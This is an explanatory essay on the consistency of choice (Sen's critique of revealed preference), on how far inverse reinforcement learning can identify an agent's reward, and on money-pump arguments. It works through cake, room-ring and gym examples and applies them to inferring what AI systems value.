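Options that a person doesn't take can also matter because they give a refusal its meaning. A person may choose to fast when there is plenty of food on the table but eat when there are only scraps, because going without would no longer be a way of turning down a good meal. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a reader who picks the official newspaper while many others are on sale. The government then bans all but the official paper and one that largely supports it, and the reader stops reading newspapers in protest.

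Even a self-interested person can violate the contraction condition when the result depends on someone else's move. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999) give this game as an example in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's points, then the column player's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
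|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| b | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| c | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

For the row player, c is never better than b and sometimes worse, so the column player can expect the row player to avoid c. With c ruled out, left is at least as good for the column player as the other columns and is better against b, so the column player picks left. The row player's best reply to left is a, which earns 2 points. If b is removed, middle is at least as good for the column player as the other columns against both remaining rows, and it earns 10 against c, so the column player picks middle. The row player's best reply to middle is then c, which earns 1 point.

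The row player has picked a from {a, b, c} and c from {a, c}, while wanting only points. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that game theorists almost never require a player's choices of strategy to be consistent across menus, because players don't care about the strategies themselves. An AI system that deals with people or other systems is often in the row player's position.

### What a choice can conflict with

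In the abstract of *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen calls the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He holds that no one can determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something external to choice behavior, such as objectives, values or norms. He argues that a statement and its denial contradict each other whoever makes them, but choices are acts, which don't assert anything. When the guest takes the small slice from one plate and the medium slice from another, her choices conflict only if we assume something more, for example that she cares about nothing except which slice she eats.

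*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the change in economic theory that Sen objected to. In classical models of utility maximization, preference comes first, and a person's choices are consistent if they serve it. Revealed preference theory starts instead with choices, treats the preference ordering as a formal summary of behavior, and defines consistency as a property of the choices themselves. Sen argues that without a prior preference for the choices to serve, the theory has no basis for judging whether they are consistent.

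*Le comportement et le concept de choix* (Baccelli, 2013) offers a thought experiment that helps in assessing Sen's thesis. Each of Sen's choosers has a twin who starts with the same beliefs and makes the same picks from every menu. The polite guest's twin has no interest in manners. The guest's choices make sense and her twin's do not, even though nobody could tell the two apart from a record of their picks.

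Bhattacharyya and colleagues define structural rationality as choosing in a way that fits one's goals, whether or not those goals are sensible, and point out that this standard still refers to the goals. Picks that are coherent for someone who wants to be polite are incoherent for someone who only wants cake.

In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, a chapter from the 1990s, Sen answers yes to the title question but accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons for using consistency conditions. For example, it is reasonable to test the weak axiom on a shopper who cares only about the goods in the basket, but only because of what the shopper cares about. The formal theory also survives his criticism. The main theorem of the 1993 paper extends Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings into a social choice can meet a short list of mild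 requirements, and Sen proves it without requiring society's choices to be internally consistent.

### Culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen distinguished two things that a chooser may rank. A culmination outcome is the end result alone. A comprehensive outcome is the end result together with the process that led to it, including the act of choosing and who performed it. Only the culmination outcome is an outcome in the sense that contrasts with histories. A comprehensive outcome includes part of the history, so a preference over comprehensive outcomes can be a process preference.

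Sen's example is a garden party with one very comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if the host insisted that she take it, but if the choice is hers, she takes a plainer seat rather than race the other guests to it. The culmination outcome of sitting in the good chair would be the same whether she or the host chose it, yet her ranking of the chairs depends on who chooses. Sen calls this chooser-dependence. Menu-dependence, in which the ranking of two options depends on what else is available, can arise for similar reasons. The guest who leaves the last apple in the fruit basket would have no qualms about eating it if somebody handed it to her.

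Sen also considered treating norms as constraints that people impose on themselves, so that a person first rules out the options the norm forbids and then picks the best of the rest, using a ranking that does not depend on the menu. The polite guest prefers large to medium and medium to small. From the plate of three she rules out large and takes medium, and from the plate of two she rules out medium and takes small.

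The same choices also follow from a preference with no constraint. For any menu, we can build a new ranking from the person's original one by moving the forbidden options below all the permitted ones and keeping the permitted ones in order. As long as the norm permits at least one option, the top of the new ranking is the best permitted option, so someone who simply maximizes the new ranking picks exactly what the constrained person picks. For every plate of cake, "she wants the large slice but won't take it" and "she likes the medium slice best on this plate" describe the same behavior. The drawback is that the new ranking usually changes with the menu.

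Observers can tell some such accounts apart by changing more than the menu. Suppose three guests at a table each take the second-largest slice. The first follows a rule against taking the largest, the second dislikes looking greedy, and the third dislikes eating more than everyone else. Alone in the kitchen with slices for everyone, the second guest takes the largest and the other two don't. If the host puts the largest slice on a guest's plate, the third guest tries to swap it, while either of the others eats it. The kitchen test works only if the guest believes nobody is watching, and the plate test works only if being served the slice doesn't change what she thinks the host expects.

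The constraint account can also be too rigid. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura developed a version of it in which people never choose what a norm forbids. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that somebody who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango in the tray, though he would leave the last pear. He weighs the norm against other considerations. A defender could reply that the norm has an exception for great cravings, and his choices fit that explanation too.

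Sen's paper gives another reason why even a single choice may reveal less than it seems to. Suppose a donkey stands between two haystacks that it cannot compare. Eating either is sensible, because neither is known to be worse and the alternative is to starve. If the donkey eats the left haystack, an observer who infers preference from choice would conclude that it considers the left one at least as good as the right one, when it has formed no such opinion.

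### Describing the options again

The most common reply to Sen is to describe the options in more detail, as in Maurice's case. "The last apple" and "one of two apples" then become different options, and a person can consistently rank one of two apples above nothing and nothing above the last apple.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalize this reply. For each option, the theorist groups together the menus on which it is the same in the respects that matter to the chooser, then labels the option with the group it came from. Choices that satisfied the contraction condition or the weak axiom still do after relabeling, and choices that violated them may now satisfy them. If no menu makes a difference, the theory is the standard one. If every menu makes a difference, no relabeled option appears on two menus, so nothing the person does can violate either condition.

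The example of the three slices of cake shows how much judgments of consistency depend on the labels. A guest who takes one slice from each of the three two-slice menus and the one three-slice menu can choose in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. The table shows how many of these fit a single ranking without ties.

| Description of a slice | Ways that fit a ranking, out of 24 | Does the polite guest fit? |
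|---|---|---|
| Its size | 6 | No |
| Its size, and whether it is the largest on the plate | 10 | Yes |
| Its position on the plate (largest, second, third) | 4 | Yes |
| Its size and the full contents of the plate | 24 | Yes |

Describing the slices by position makes the polite guest's choices consistent, and it also gives the strictest of the four tests. A guest who likes the medium slice best and the large one least, perhaps because of the icing, would pass the test based on size but fail this one. Redescribing the options can therefore produce a demanding test, if somebody has a reason to choose the new description.

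Baccelli defends the contraction condition against Sen in the same way. The guest who always takes the second-largest slice satisfies it once we describe slices by position, which is how she thinks about them. The person who fasts also cares about which menu she faces. If she could choose between a table with a feast and a table with scraps, she would choose the table with the feast so that she could decline it, and her choices between tables satisfy the condition.

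Baccelli's objection to the tea example is different. If the guest hears about the cocaine first and later has to choose between tea and home, she will still go home. Her choices are inconsistent only if she sees the short menu first, but a choice function assigns a choice to each menu regardless of order. Once she has learned all she can from the menus, her choices are consistent. Baccelli acknowledges that this assumes she is learning about a single real situation from all the menus, and that one could instead treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation. The assumption is doubtful for a language model that starts every trial with no memory of the others. Such a model could accept tea from the short menu and decline it from the long one indefinitely, with a good reason each time.

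Baccelli concludes that Sen's puzzle cases do not refute the contraction condition, because sensible choices seem always to satisfy it under a description where it still rules out some choices. But finding that description requires knowing what the chooser cares about, so the defense strengthens Sen's main thesis. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly argue that a theorist can relabel the apples only after learning which norm the guest follows. They reject Bossert and Suzumura's suggestion that such models reconcile the theory with Sen's criticism.

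Franz Dietrich and Christian List include the chooser's concerns in the model. In *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016), every option has properties, some of which motivate the agent in a given context, and the agent chooses the option whose motivating properties it most prefers. Context may change which properties motivate the agent, as when a formal dinner makes someone think about manners. Or the motivating properties may stay the same but include some that concern the context, such as being the largest slice on the plate. Because the same properties can appear in new combinations, the model can also be used to predict choices from new menus. If size and being the largest are all that motivates the guest, we know what she will take from a plate of nine slices. Labeling every slice with its whole menu gives no prediction for a plate nobody has seen. The modeler still has to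 propose the list of properties, and more than one list may fit the same choices.

### What "preference" names

Some economists would say that their subject doesn't need what Sen is asking for. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economic data consist of choices and that economic models make no claims about what happens in the brain. On this view, evidence from psychology or neuroscience cannot directly support or refute such a model. A theory of demand has to predict how purchases change when a price rises, and if it does, economists don't need to know the shopper's reasons. The polite guest doesn't refute this view either. Her choices show that a model defined on slices predicts badly, but economists can replace it with a model defined on positions and test that on further choices.

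A related defense, called neo-Samuelsonian, treats preferences as summaries of stable patterns in behavior without denying that motives exist. It allows that norms, institutions and mental processes may all help produce these patterns, so Sen's insistence on external factors seems compatible with it. In a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, Cyril Hédoin accepts that this defense answers part of Sen's critique but argues that the critique still applies outside consumer choice and markets.

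Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are states of mind. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) he defines them as total comparative evaluations, or rankings that take into account everything the person considers relevant. They lead to choices only when combined with beliefs. Romeo drinks poison when he could have waited for Juliet to wake, but this doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her, since he thinks she is dead. Defining preference as choice leaves out his mistaken belief. Dietrich and List take a similar view in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), where they compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which physicists also accept because a successful theory relies on them.

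Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) replies that examples of this sort show only that a theorist must take the chooser's beliefs into account to describe the options correctly, which is not enough to support Hausman's conclusion. Romeo believed he was choosing between death and life without Juliet. Thoma argues that if the options are described that way, "preference" can still refer to a pattern in what people choose, and the theory depends on mental states only to a limited extent.

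Baccelli's example of the twins challenges that limit. The twins share all their beliefs and differ only in whether they care about manners, so beliefs alone do not determine whether to describe a slice by its size or its position. A defender of Thoma's position could look at how the twins behave in other situations, such as alone in the kitchen. That evidence would still be behavioral, but it would go beyond the choices whose consistency was in question. The dispute may matter most to someone trying to predict how an AI system will behave in new situations. A summary of its choices is enough for menus like those already tried, while an interpretation that names a motive is useful when it predicts behavior elsewhere.

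### What a consistency test must state in advance

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that a test of the weak axiom always tests both whether the chooser is consistent and whether the observer has described the options as the chooser sees them. Suppose a diner orders beef stew on some days and rice salad on others, from the same two-item menu. The diner looks inconsistent until the observer learns that the stew days are cold and the salad days hot. Any option has endlessly many features, including the weather in which somebody eats it, and the observer cannot tell from the choices which ones matter to the diner. If the choices violate the axiom, then the chooser is inconsistent, the description is wrong, or both. Even if the choices satisfy the axiom, the chooser may still be inconsistent, because the correct description might have revealed a violation.

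They allow that the test would be conclusive if the observer controlled every feature of the situation and knew it, which they consider very unlikely for people. With software, experimenters can come closer by running the same model twice from an identical starting state and changing only the list of options, which rules out differences in hunger, weather or memories of earlier trials. But adding an option also changes the situation. This is a problem for tests of whether irrelevant options affect language models' choices, because a third answer in a prompt may change what the question appears to mean.

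Since no description is neutral, an experimenter testing for consistency has to state which features of a menu may count before anyone sees the results. If only the size of a slice and whether it is the largest on the plate may count, 14 of the 24 possible ways of choosing would be failures, but none would be if the experimenter added features after each surprise. For the agent in room X, the experimenter might declare that the bin may count only if the agent uses it, in which case staying put because the bin is there is a failure. If the bin may also count as information about the room, the experimenter should first tell the agent what the bin is for and then offer both menus. The agent would then fail only if it still switched.

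## How much of a reward function behavior can identify

Once an observer has decided which features of a situation may matter to an agent, they can try to estimate how much each one does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* attempts this for agents that act over many steps. The observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, assumes the policy is good by the agent's own standard, and infers a reward function that the policy serves. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives three algorithms for doing this and suggests using them to copy skilled behavior and to find out what a natural system optimizes.

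A state is the situation the agent is in, such as being in room Y. An action is something the agent can do there, such as staying or moving on. The transitions give the probability of each next state after each action. In the ring, each action leads to one certain next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. That number may depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on both and the next state. The discount rate shrinks later rewards, so at a rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81. The agent tries to maximize its total discounted reward.

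A reward function is more constrained than a utility function over whole histories because it has to score steps one at a time. Many reward functions can still fit the same observed behavior.

### Rewards that fit the same policy

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons why a policy doesn't uniquely identify the reward. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the one observed. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount everywhere, changes the units without changing the optimal behavior. Finally, two rewards that differ in more than units may make the same actions optimal in the environment where the policy was observed.

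In one example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little, if it passes through y whenever doing so adds no steps. New walls can help distinguish these explanations. In one layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it values y and gives some idea of how much.

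Amin and Singh call this last kind of ambiguity experimental, since experiments can reduce it. They call the other two representational and treat them as superficial. That seems right for changes of units, but a constant reward is harder to dismiss when the question is whether a system has goals at all, because an agent with a constant reward has none. Amin and Singh do not require their algorithm to recognize such an agent, saying that in practice people usually study agents they already believe to have some non-trivial reward.

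### Potential shaping in the three rooms

A larger family of rival rewards comes from work on training. Designers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, and they want to do so without changing what the best policy is. Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Let Φ be a *potential*, which is any assignment of numbers to states, and let γ be the discount rate. For every step from state s to state s′, the designer may add

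γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the optimal policies stay the same. Apart from changes of units, no other addition is safe unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the potential is 1 in room Z and 0 in the others. Entering Z then adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward. Leaving Z adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and each step of staying there adds 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Judging by these numbers, the agent would seem to like entering Z, dislike leaving it, and slightly dislike staying there.

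Yet it behaves exactly like an agent without those preferences. In the table, the run never ends, and paying reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 per door.

| Start and plan | Fee only, discount 0.9 | Fee and shaping, discount 0.9 | Same fee and shaping, discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In X, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In X, make one tour, then stay | −1.355 | −1.355 | −0.675 |
| In Y, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
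| In Y, move to Z, then stay | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| In Z, stay | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| In Z, move to X, then stay | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

At a discount rate of 0.9, shaping subtracts 1 from every plan that starts in Z and nothing from the rest. The agent cannot choose where it starts, so shaping does not change how it ranks the plans available from each room. The bonus for entering Z offsets the later penalties, because the boredom penalty for staying forever adds up to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1, the same as the penalty for leaving at once.

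This depends on the run going on forever. If it stopped as soon as the agent stepped from Y into Z, the agent would keep the 0.9. The usual remedy is to give the end of a run a potential of 0, so that the agent receives a reward of -1 when a run ends in Z.

Shaping cannot explain why an agent would pay to go round. On a tour from X, the agent gains 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when it enters Z on the second step and loses 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 when it leaves on the third. These cancel, so shaping gives the agent nothing to offset the fees. If an agent keeps paying to go round, and it maximizes a reward on rooms and moves and also cares about the fee, then it gets something from moving that no potential can supply.

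### What unlimited data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows which reward functions remain possible when the observer has unlimited data from one environment. Which ones remain depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

An optimal agent's behavior shows which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are. If the agent stays put in every room, going through a door might reduce its return by 0.5 or 500, and the reduction might differ from door to door. This result also assumes that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time. Otherwise, an action it never takes might be just as good as those it takes, and a constant reward would again fit its behavior.

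A *Boltzmann* chooser makes larger mistakes less often than smaller ones. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. In the fee-only example with β = 2, staying beats moving by 0.5, so the odds of staying are e to 1 and the agent stays about 73% of the time. An observer who knows β can work out the gap of 0.5 from that percentage. The observer can now also rule out a constant reward, because it would make the agent stay half the time.

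The noise therefore helps the observer, but it doesn't help detect potential shaping. Shaping lowers Q by the same amount for every action in a given state, so the action probabilities stay the same. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains by counting how much of the reward remains undetermined for a closely related kind of noisy agent. With three rooms and two actions, there are six rewards to find, but the policy supplies only three independent numbers, the probability of staying in each room. This leaves three free numbers, one for each room, which correspond to the potentials.

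Skalse and colleagues find a further ambiguity when rewards may depend on where an action leads. Suppose moving from X leads to Y half the time and to Z half the time. The agent's choices depend only on the average reward of the two results, so rewards of 1 and 1 fit its behavior as well as 0 and 2, or −98 and 100. If the chance of reaching Y then rises to 60%, the averages become 1, 0.8 and −18.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment's transitions differ from the old one's, a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly can imply any value for an action. A reward inferred from a system's behavior in testing may therefore be unreliable after release. This ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action.

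### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh show how much an experimenter could learn by redesigning the environment at will. They assume an optimal agent whose reward depends only on its state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent choices between pairs. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble that ends permanently in the best or the worst state. If the agent values X at 0, Y at 0.3 and Z at 1, then in Y it accepts the gamble when the chance of Z is above 30% and refuses when it is below. By halving the range each time, the experimenter can place the value of Y within 0.01 in seven offers. The experimenter can run this process on all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

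The result determines the reward up to shift and scale, provided the reward isn't constant. Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tested their approach on ten-by-ten grids where the experimenter could only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. With a single maze, even the best inference they tried was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

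Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the action as well, and assume a noisy agent with a known amount of noise. Observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates, is then usually enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. Knowing the amount of noise also fixes the reward's scale. The last column of the table above shows why a second discount rate helps. At 0.5, an agent with the shaped reward would accept the fee to move from Y to Z, while an agent whose reward included only the fee would stay.

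*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "differ enough" into a condition one can check. With two discount rates in one environment, the observer subtracts one action's table of transition probabilities from another's. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the number of independent rows in the result is one less than the number of states. For the ring, with columns for X, Y and Z, staying minus moving gives the rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). These rows sum to zero and any two are independent, so the ring has two independent rows for its three rooms and meets the condition.

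Reversing the doors, so that X leads to Z, could serve the same purpose as changing the discount rate, depending on what the agent can care about. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a second environment fails to identify the reward if a potential in the first and another potential in the second can produce the same shaped reward. For a noisy agent in the ring, when the observer knows the agent's noise and discounting, this test and the other results leave the following unknown.

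| The reward may depend on | Original ring | Original and reversed doors | Original ring at two discount rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room | A constant | A constant | A constant |
| The room and the action | A potential for each room | A constant | A constant |
| The room, the action and where it leads | A potential for each room | A potential for each room | A constant |

Reversing the doors works in the middle row because the reward for "moving on from Y" stays at 0.9 when the move leads to X instead of Z. The bonus then no longer cancels. In the bottom row, the bonus is attached to entering Z from either side, so it cancels in the reversed ring and in any other arrangement of doors. The bottom row also leaves out transitions that never occur. For example, the original ring doesn't show what a direct step from X to Z would be worth.

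In the top row, the least data identifies the most about the reward function because only the room is assumed to matter. That assumption rules out process preferences before any choices are observed, so testing whether the agent cares about its moves requires one of the other rows.

An experimenter can't set the discount rate directly, because it belongs to the agent, but can imitate heavier discounting by making the run more likely to stop at each step. This reduces the value of future rewards in the same way, but it works only if the agent attaches no reward to stopping. If the agent minds being stopped in Z more than in X, that difference can keep the experiment from detecting the potential.

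Exact identification can also be sensitive to error. Cao and colleagues note that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89 separate the candidates in theory, but the difference in behavior would be hard to measure.

Some facts about a reward function stay hidden however many environments the experimenter uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment that contains a variable, such as the weather, that changes without being affected by the agent or anything else. If it sometimes rains on the ring, the agent may love or hate the rain, but its choices never show which, because they don't affect the weather. To find out, the experimenter would have to give the agent some control over the rain.

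### A seeker and an avoider that act alike

Everything so far assumes that the agent's choices serve its reward, either perfectly or with a known kind of noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner may be excellent, lazy, biased or perverse. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

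If a planner can be any mapping from reward functions to policies, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, selects the wrong pairs.

Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behavior can be run to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Several absurd pairs are barely more complicated than it. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always follows the observed policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming a proof, that the pair a sensible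 person would accept is more complicated than these, because it has to record in detail how and when the agent falls short of maximizing its reward. If so, choosing the simplest pair would favor the absurd ones.

They also show that any pair has a mirror image. Suppose a competent agent is rewarded for being in Z. Its mirror image is rewarded for avoiding Z but reliably picks the action that is worst by its own reward function. Turning one into the other takes two minus signs, so the two descriptions are about equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one can devise a programming language in which this isn't true, but the language would have to be an odd one.

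The seeker and the avoider both walk from X through Y to Z and stop. Both set off the other way when the doors are reversed, and both make the same trade-offs to take the same shortcuts. Testing them in a new environment can't tell them apart, because the avoider always makes the worst choice for its own goal.

The difference between the seeker and the avoider matters if the planner changes. Further training that repaired the avoider's reasoning would send it away from Z, while the same training would leave the seeker heading toward Z. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants. A functionalist may reply that the distinction is only verbal, because anything that steers toward Z in all circumstances wants to be in Z. This seems sound if the only aim is to predict the agent as it now is, since both descriptions predict the same behavior. But the reply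 depends on a view of what wanting is, and that view doesn't come from the observed behavior.

The reply is less helpful when an agent is only partly irrational. Suppose the doors are free and an agent stays in X. It may be farsighted and value Z no more than X. Or it may value Z at 5, X at 1 and Y at 0, but look only one step ahead, so it never goes through Y to reach Z. An experiment can distinguish these two agents. If a new door leads straight from X to Z, the shortsighted agent takes it and the farsighted one has no reason to. But this works only because the observer had already narrowed the planners to two. If all planners are allowed, an agent that takes the new door could also be one that values X most and mistakenly goes through any new door it sees.

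Observing an agent in varied environments narrows down its possible reward functions once the observer assumes a model of how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary assumptions *normative assumptions*. They argue that people must share some of these, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish, and they couldn't have learned this from behavior alone.

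### Assuming the wrong kind of chooser

An observer who has to assume a model of the agent may assume the wrong one. Almost all the results above assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Studies of people and other animals suggest that *hyperbolic* discounting fits their behavior better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant, so value drops steeply at first and more slowly later.

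*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym example in which k is 1. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that gives 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode. Before the agent buys the membership, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

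Agents with the same reward and the same discounting can respond differently to the reversal. A resolute agent sticks to its first plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership.

Suppose an observer of the naive agent assumes ordinary exponential discounting. Because the agent paid for a membership and went straight home, the observer has to conclude that it values buying memberships at least as much as doing nothing. In fact the agent dislikes paying and wants to be fit, so the observer has mistaken a failed attempt to get fit for a preference for buying memberships.

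Even when an observer knows how an agent discounts, the agent's behavior doesn't fully identify its reward. For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate show that the reward remains ambiguous up to an adjusted form of potential shaping. They also prove that, in nearly every environment whose episodes must end, the inferred reward is too ambiguous to give the right policy for an agent that weighs a one-step delay differently. An observer may therefore predict the hyperbolic agent well in such an environment and still not know what a more patient agent with the same reward would do.

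Other wrong assumptions cause similar errors. If an agent stays put 73% of the time and the observer takes β to be 1 when it is 2, the observer will think the agent minds the door fee twice as much as it does. A mistake the agent makes consistently causes a worse error, because an observer who models mistakes only as random noise will take the repetition as evidence of preference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller ones. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of the agent from data instead of assuming it, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

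With an AI system, an observer can at least measure the randomness directly, by restarting the system from the same state many times and counting how often it picks each action. But the counts don't show whether a rare action is a mistake or something the system occasionally prefers.

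## Money pumps and what being exploited shows

A better sign that an action was a mistake is that it led to a loss the agent itself would want to avoid. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each accepted by the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) traces the idea to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that circular preferences are irrational, and some writers on AI use them to predict that capable systems will maximize expected utility. Both arguments depend on knowing the agent's own standards.

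### Ten coins for seven

Suppose the agent on the ring prefers each next room to the last by more than a coin, so it starts in X with 10 coins and returns to X with 7. If only the final room and the coins count, and more coins are better, the walk is a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Staying put is better here because it leaves the agent in X with all 10 coins.

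This verdict relies on four assumptions. For each one, the table describes an agent that takes the same walk although the assumption is false.

| Assumption | An agent for which it is false |
|---|---|
| Only the final room and the coins count | Values a completed tour at 5 coins |
| More coins are better | Wants to be rid of its coins |
| Preferences stay the same during the walk | Wants to be in Y at nine o'clock, in Z at ten and in X at eleven |
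| The agent knows which offers will follow | Has circular preferences and takes each door to be the last |

The best-known presentation of the money pump argument for readers interested in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In it, someone with circular tastes in pizza toppings pays a penny and ends up with the slice they started with. Yudkowsky concedes in a note that this assumes the person wants money, and suggests that anyone who doubts the assumption think of the penny as time the agent could have spent on something else it wanted. This helps with an agent that has no use for coins but has other projects, though not with one that enjoys walking, because that agent spent its time on what it wanted.

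If an agent's preferences change between trades, each trade is an improvement by the preferences the agent has at the time, and there may be no single standard by which the whole sequence is a loss. This could be true of a language model that receives a new instruction before every step.

The agent's knowledge matters because a loss may come from ignorance rather than from its preferences, so Rabinowicz describes the exploiter as a clever bookie "who doesn't know more than the agent herself". Suppose the agent on the ring knows it will meet at most three doors and that refusing one ends the run. It can reason backward from the last door. If it were in Z with 8 coins, it would go on to X, so going on from Y means ending in X with 7 coins. It prefers Y with 9, so it pays one coin to enter Y and stays there. Its preferences are still circular, but it has bought something it likes better than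 what it had.

Gustafsson (2022), a book-length defense of money-pump arguments, accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump but gives others that work on agents who look ahead. One such pump can be set up with the three rooms. The agent has 10 coins, and the experimenter announces the whole sequence of offers in advance.

1. It can pay 1 coin to live in X.
2. If it declines, it can live in Z for free.
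3. If it declines again, it must choose between X and Y, both free.

At the last choice, the agent would take Y over X. If it declined Z at the second choice, it would therefore end up with Y, which it likes less than Z, so it would accept Z. If it declined X at the first choice, it would therefore end up with Z, and it prefers X to Z by more than a coin. So it pays a coin for X at the start and ends up with X and 9 coins, although it could have had X and 10 coins by declining twice and then choosing X. An agent that could commit to a plan would avoid the loss, but Gustafsson argues against this solution too.

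Even an agent with stable circular preferences and no foresight may avoid exploitation if the price is too high. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that the usual argument needs the agent to prefer each new item to the old one plus a payment. If our agent prefers each next room by only half a coin, it never pays a coin to go through a door. The exploiter could instead charge a coin with a probability of one in ten, which costs the agent a tenth of a coin on average. But no one can make payments or probabilities arbitrarily small, so sufficiently weak preferences cannot be pumped. Not being exploited is therefore weak evidence that an agent's preferences form a ranking.

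### Selling the whole tour at once

In a money pump, the agent receives offers one at a time. An experimenter can instead offer it the whole tour as a single purchase, in which it starts in X, pays 3 coins, goes through all three doors and ends back in X.

An agent that values a tour at 5 coins buys the package for 3, because the 7 coins it has left plus the tour are worth more to it than the 10 coins it started with. An agent that cares only about the final room and the coins refuses, because it would be paying 3 coins to end up where it already is. If it refuses the package but then makes the same trip by paying one coin for each move, its judgment of the whole conflicts with its judgments of the parts. The agent that wants to be rid of its coins also buys the package, but it would still buy at 6 coins, when the agent that values a tour at 5 would refuse.

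The test works only if the agent doesn't care about the packaging itself. An agent might like deciding at each door, just as Sen's guest at the garden party cares who chooses her chair. To check for this, the experimenter can sell a single door both as an ordinary step and as a one-door package with advance payment. If the agent accepts one and refuses the other, packaging matters to it, and its refusal of the full tour shows little. The agent might also want to keep the right to stop in Y if Y turns out to be pleasant, and it would lose that right by buying the package. The experimenter can deal with this by selling the package with a right to stop and a refund for unused doors.

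This control is especially important for language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the models' preferences change with how the options are presented. A model might turn down a package but accept its parts merely because the two prompts are worded differently.

If the conflict persists after the control, it may still have more than one cause. The agent may have circular preferences among the rooms, or it may have failed to add up the fees. To help distinguish these, we can tell the agent before the first door that two more doors will follow and what they cost. If it then stays in X, it was probably making a mistake about the total. If it goes to Y and stops there, it is behaving like the agent above that had circular preferences and foresight.

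### From avoided losses to expected utility

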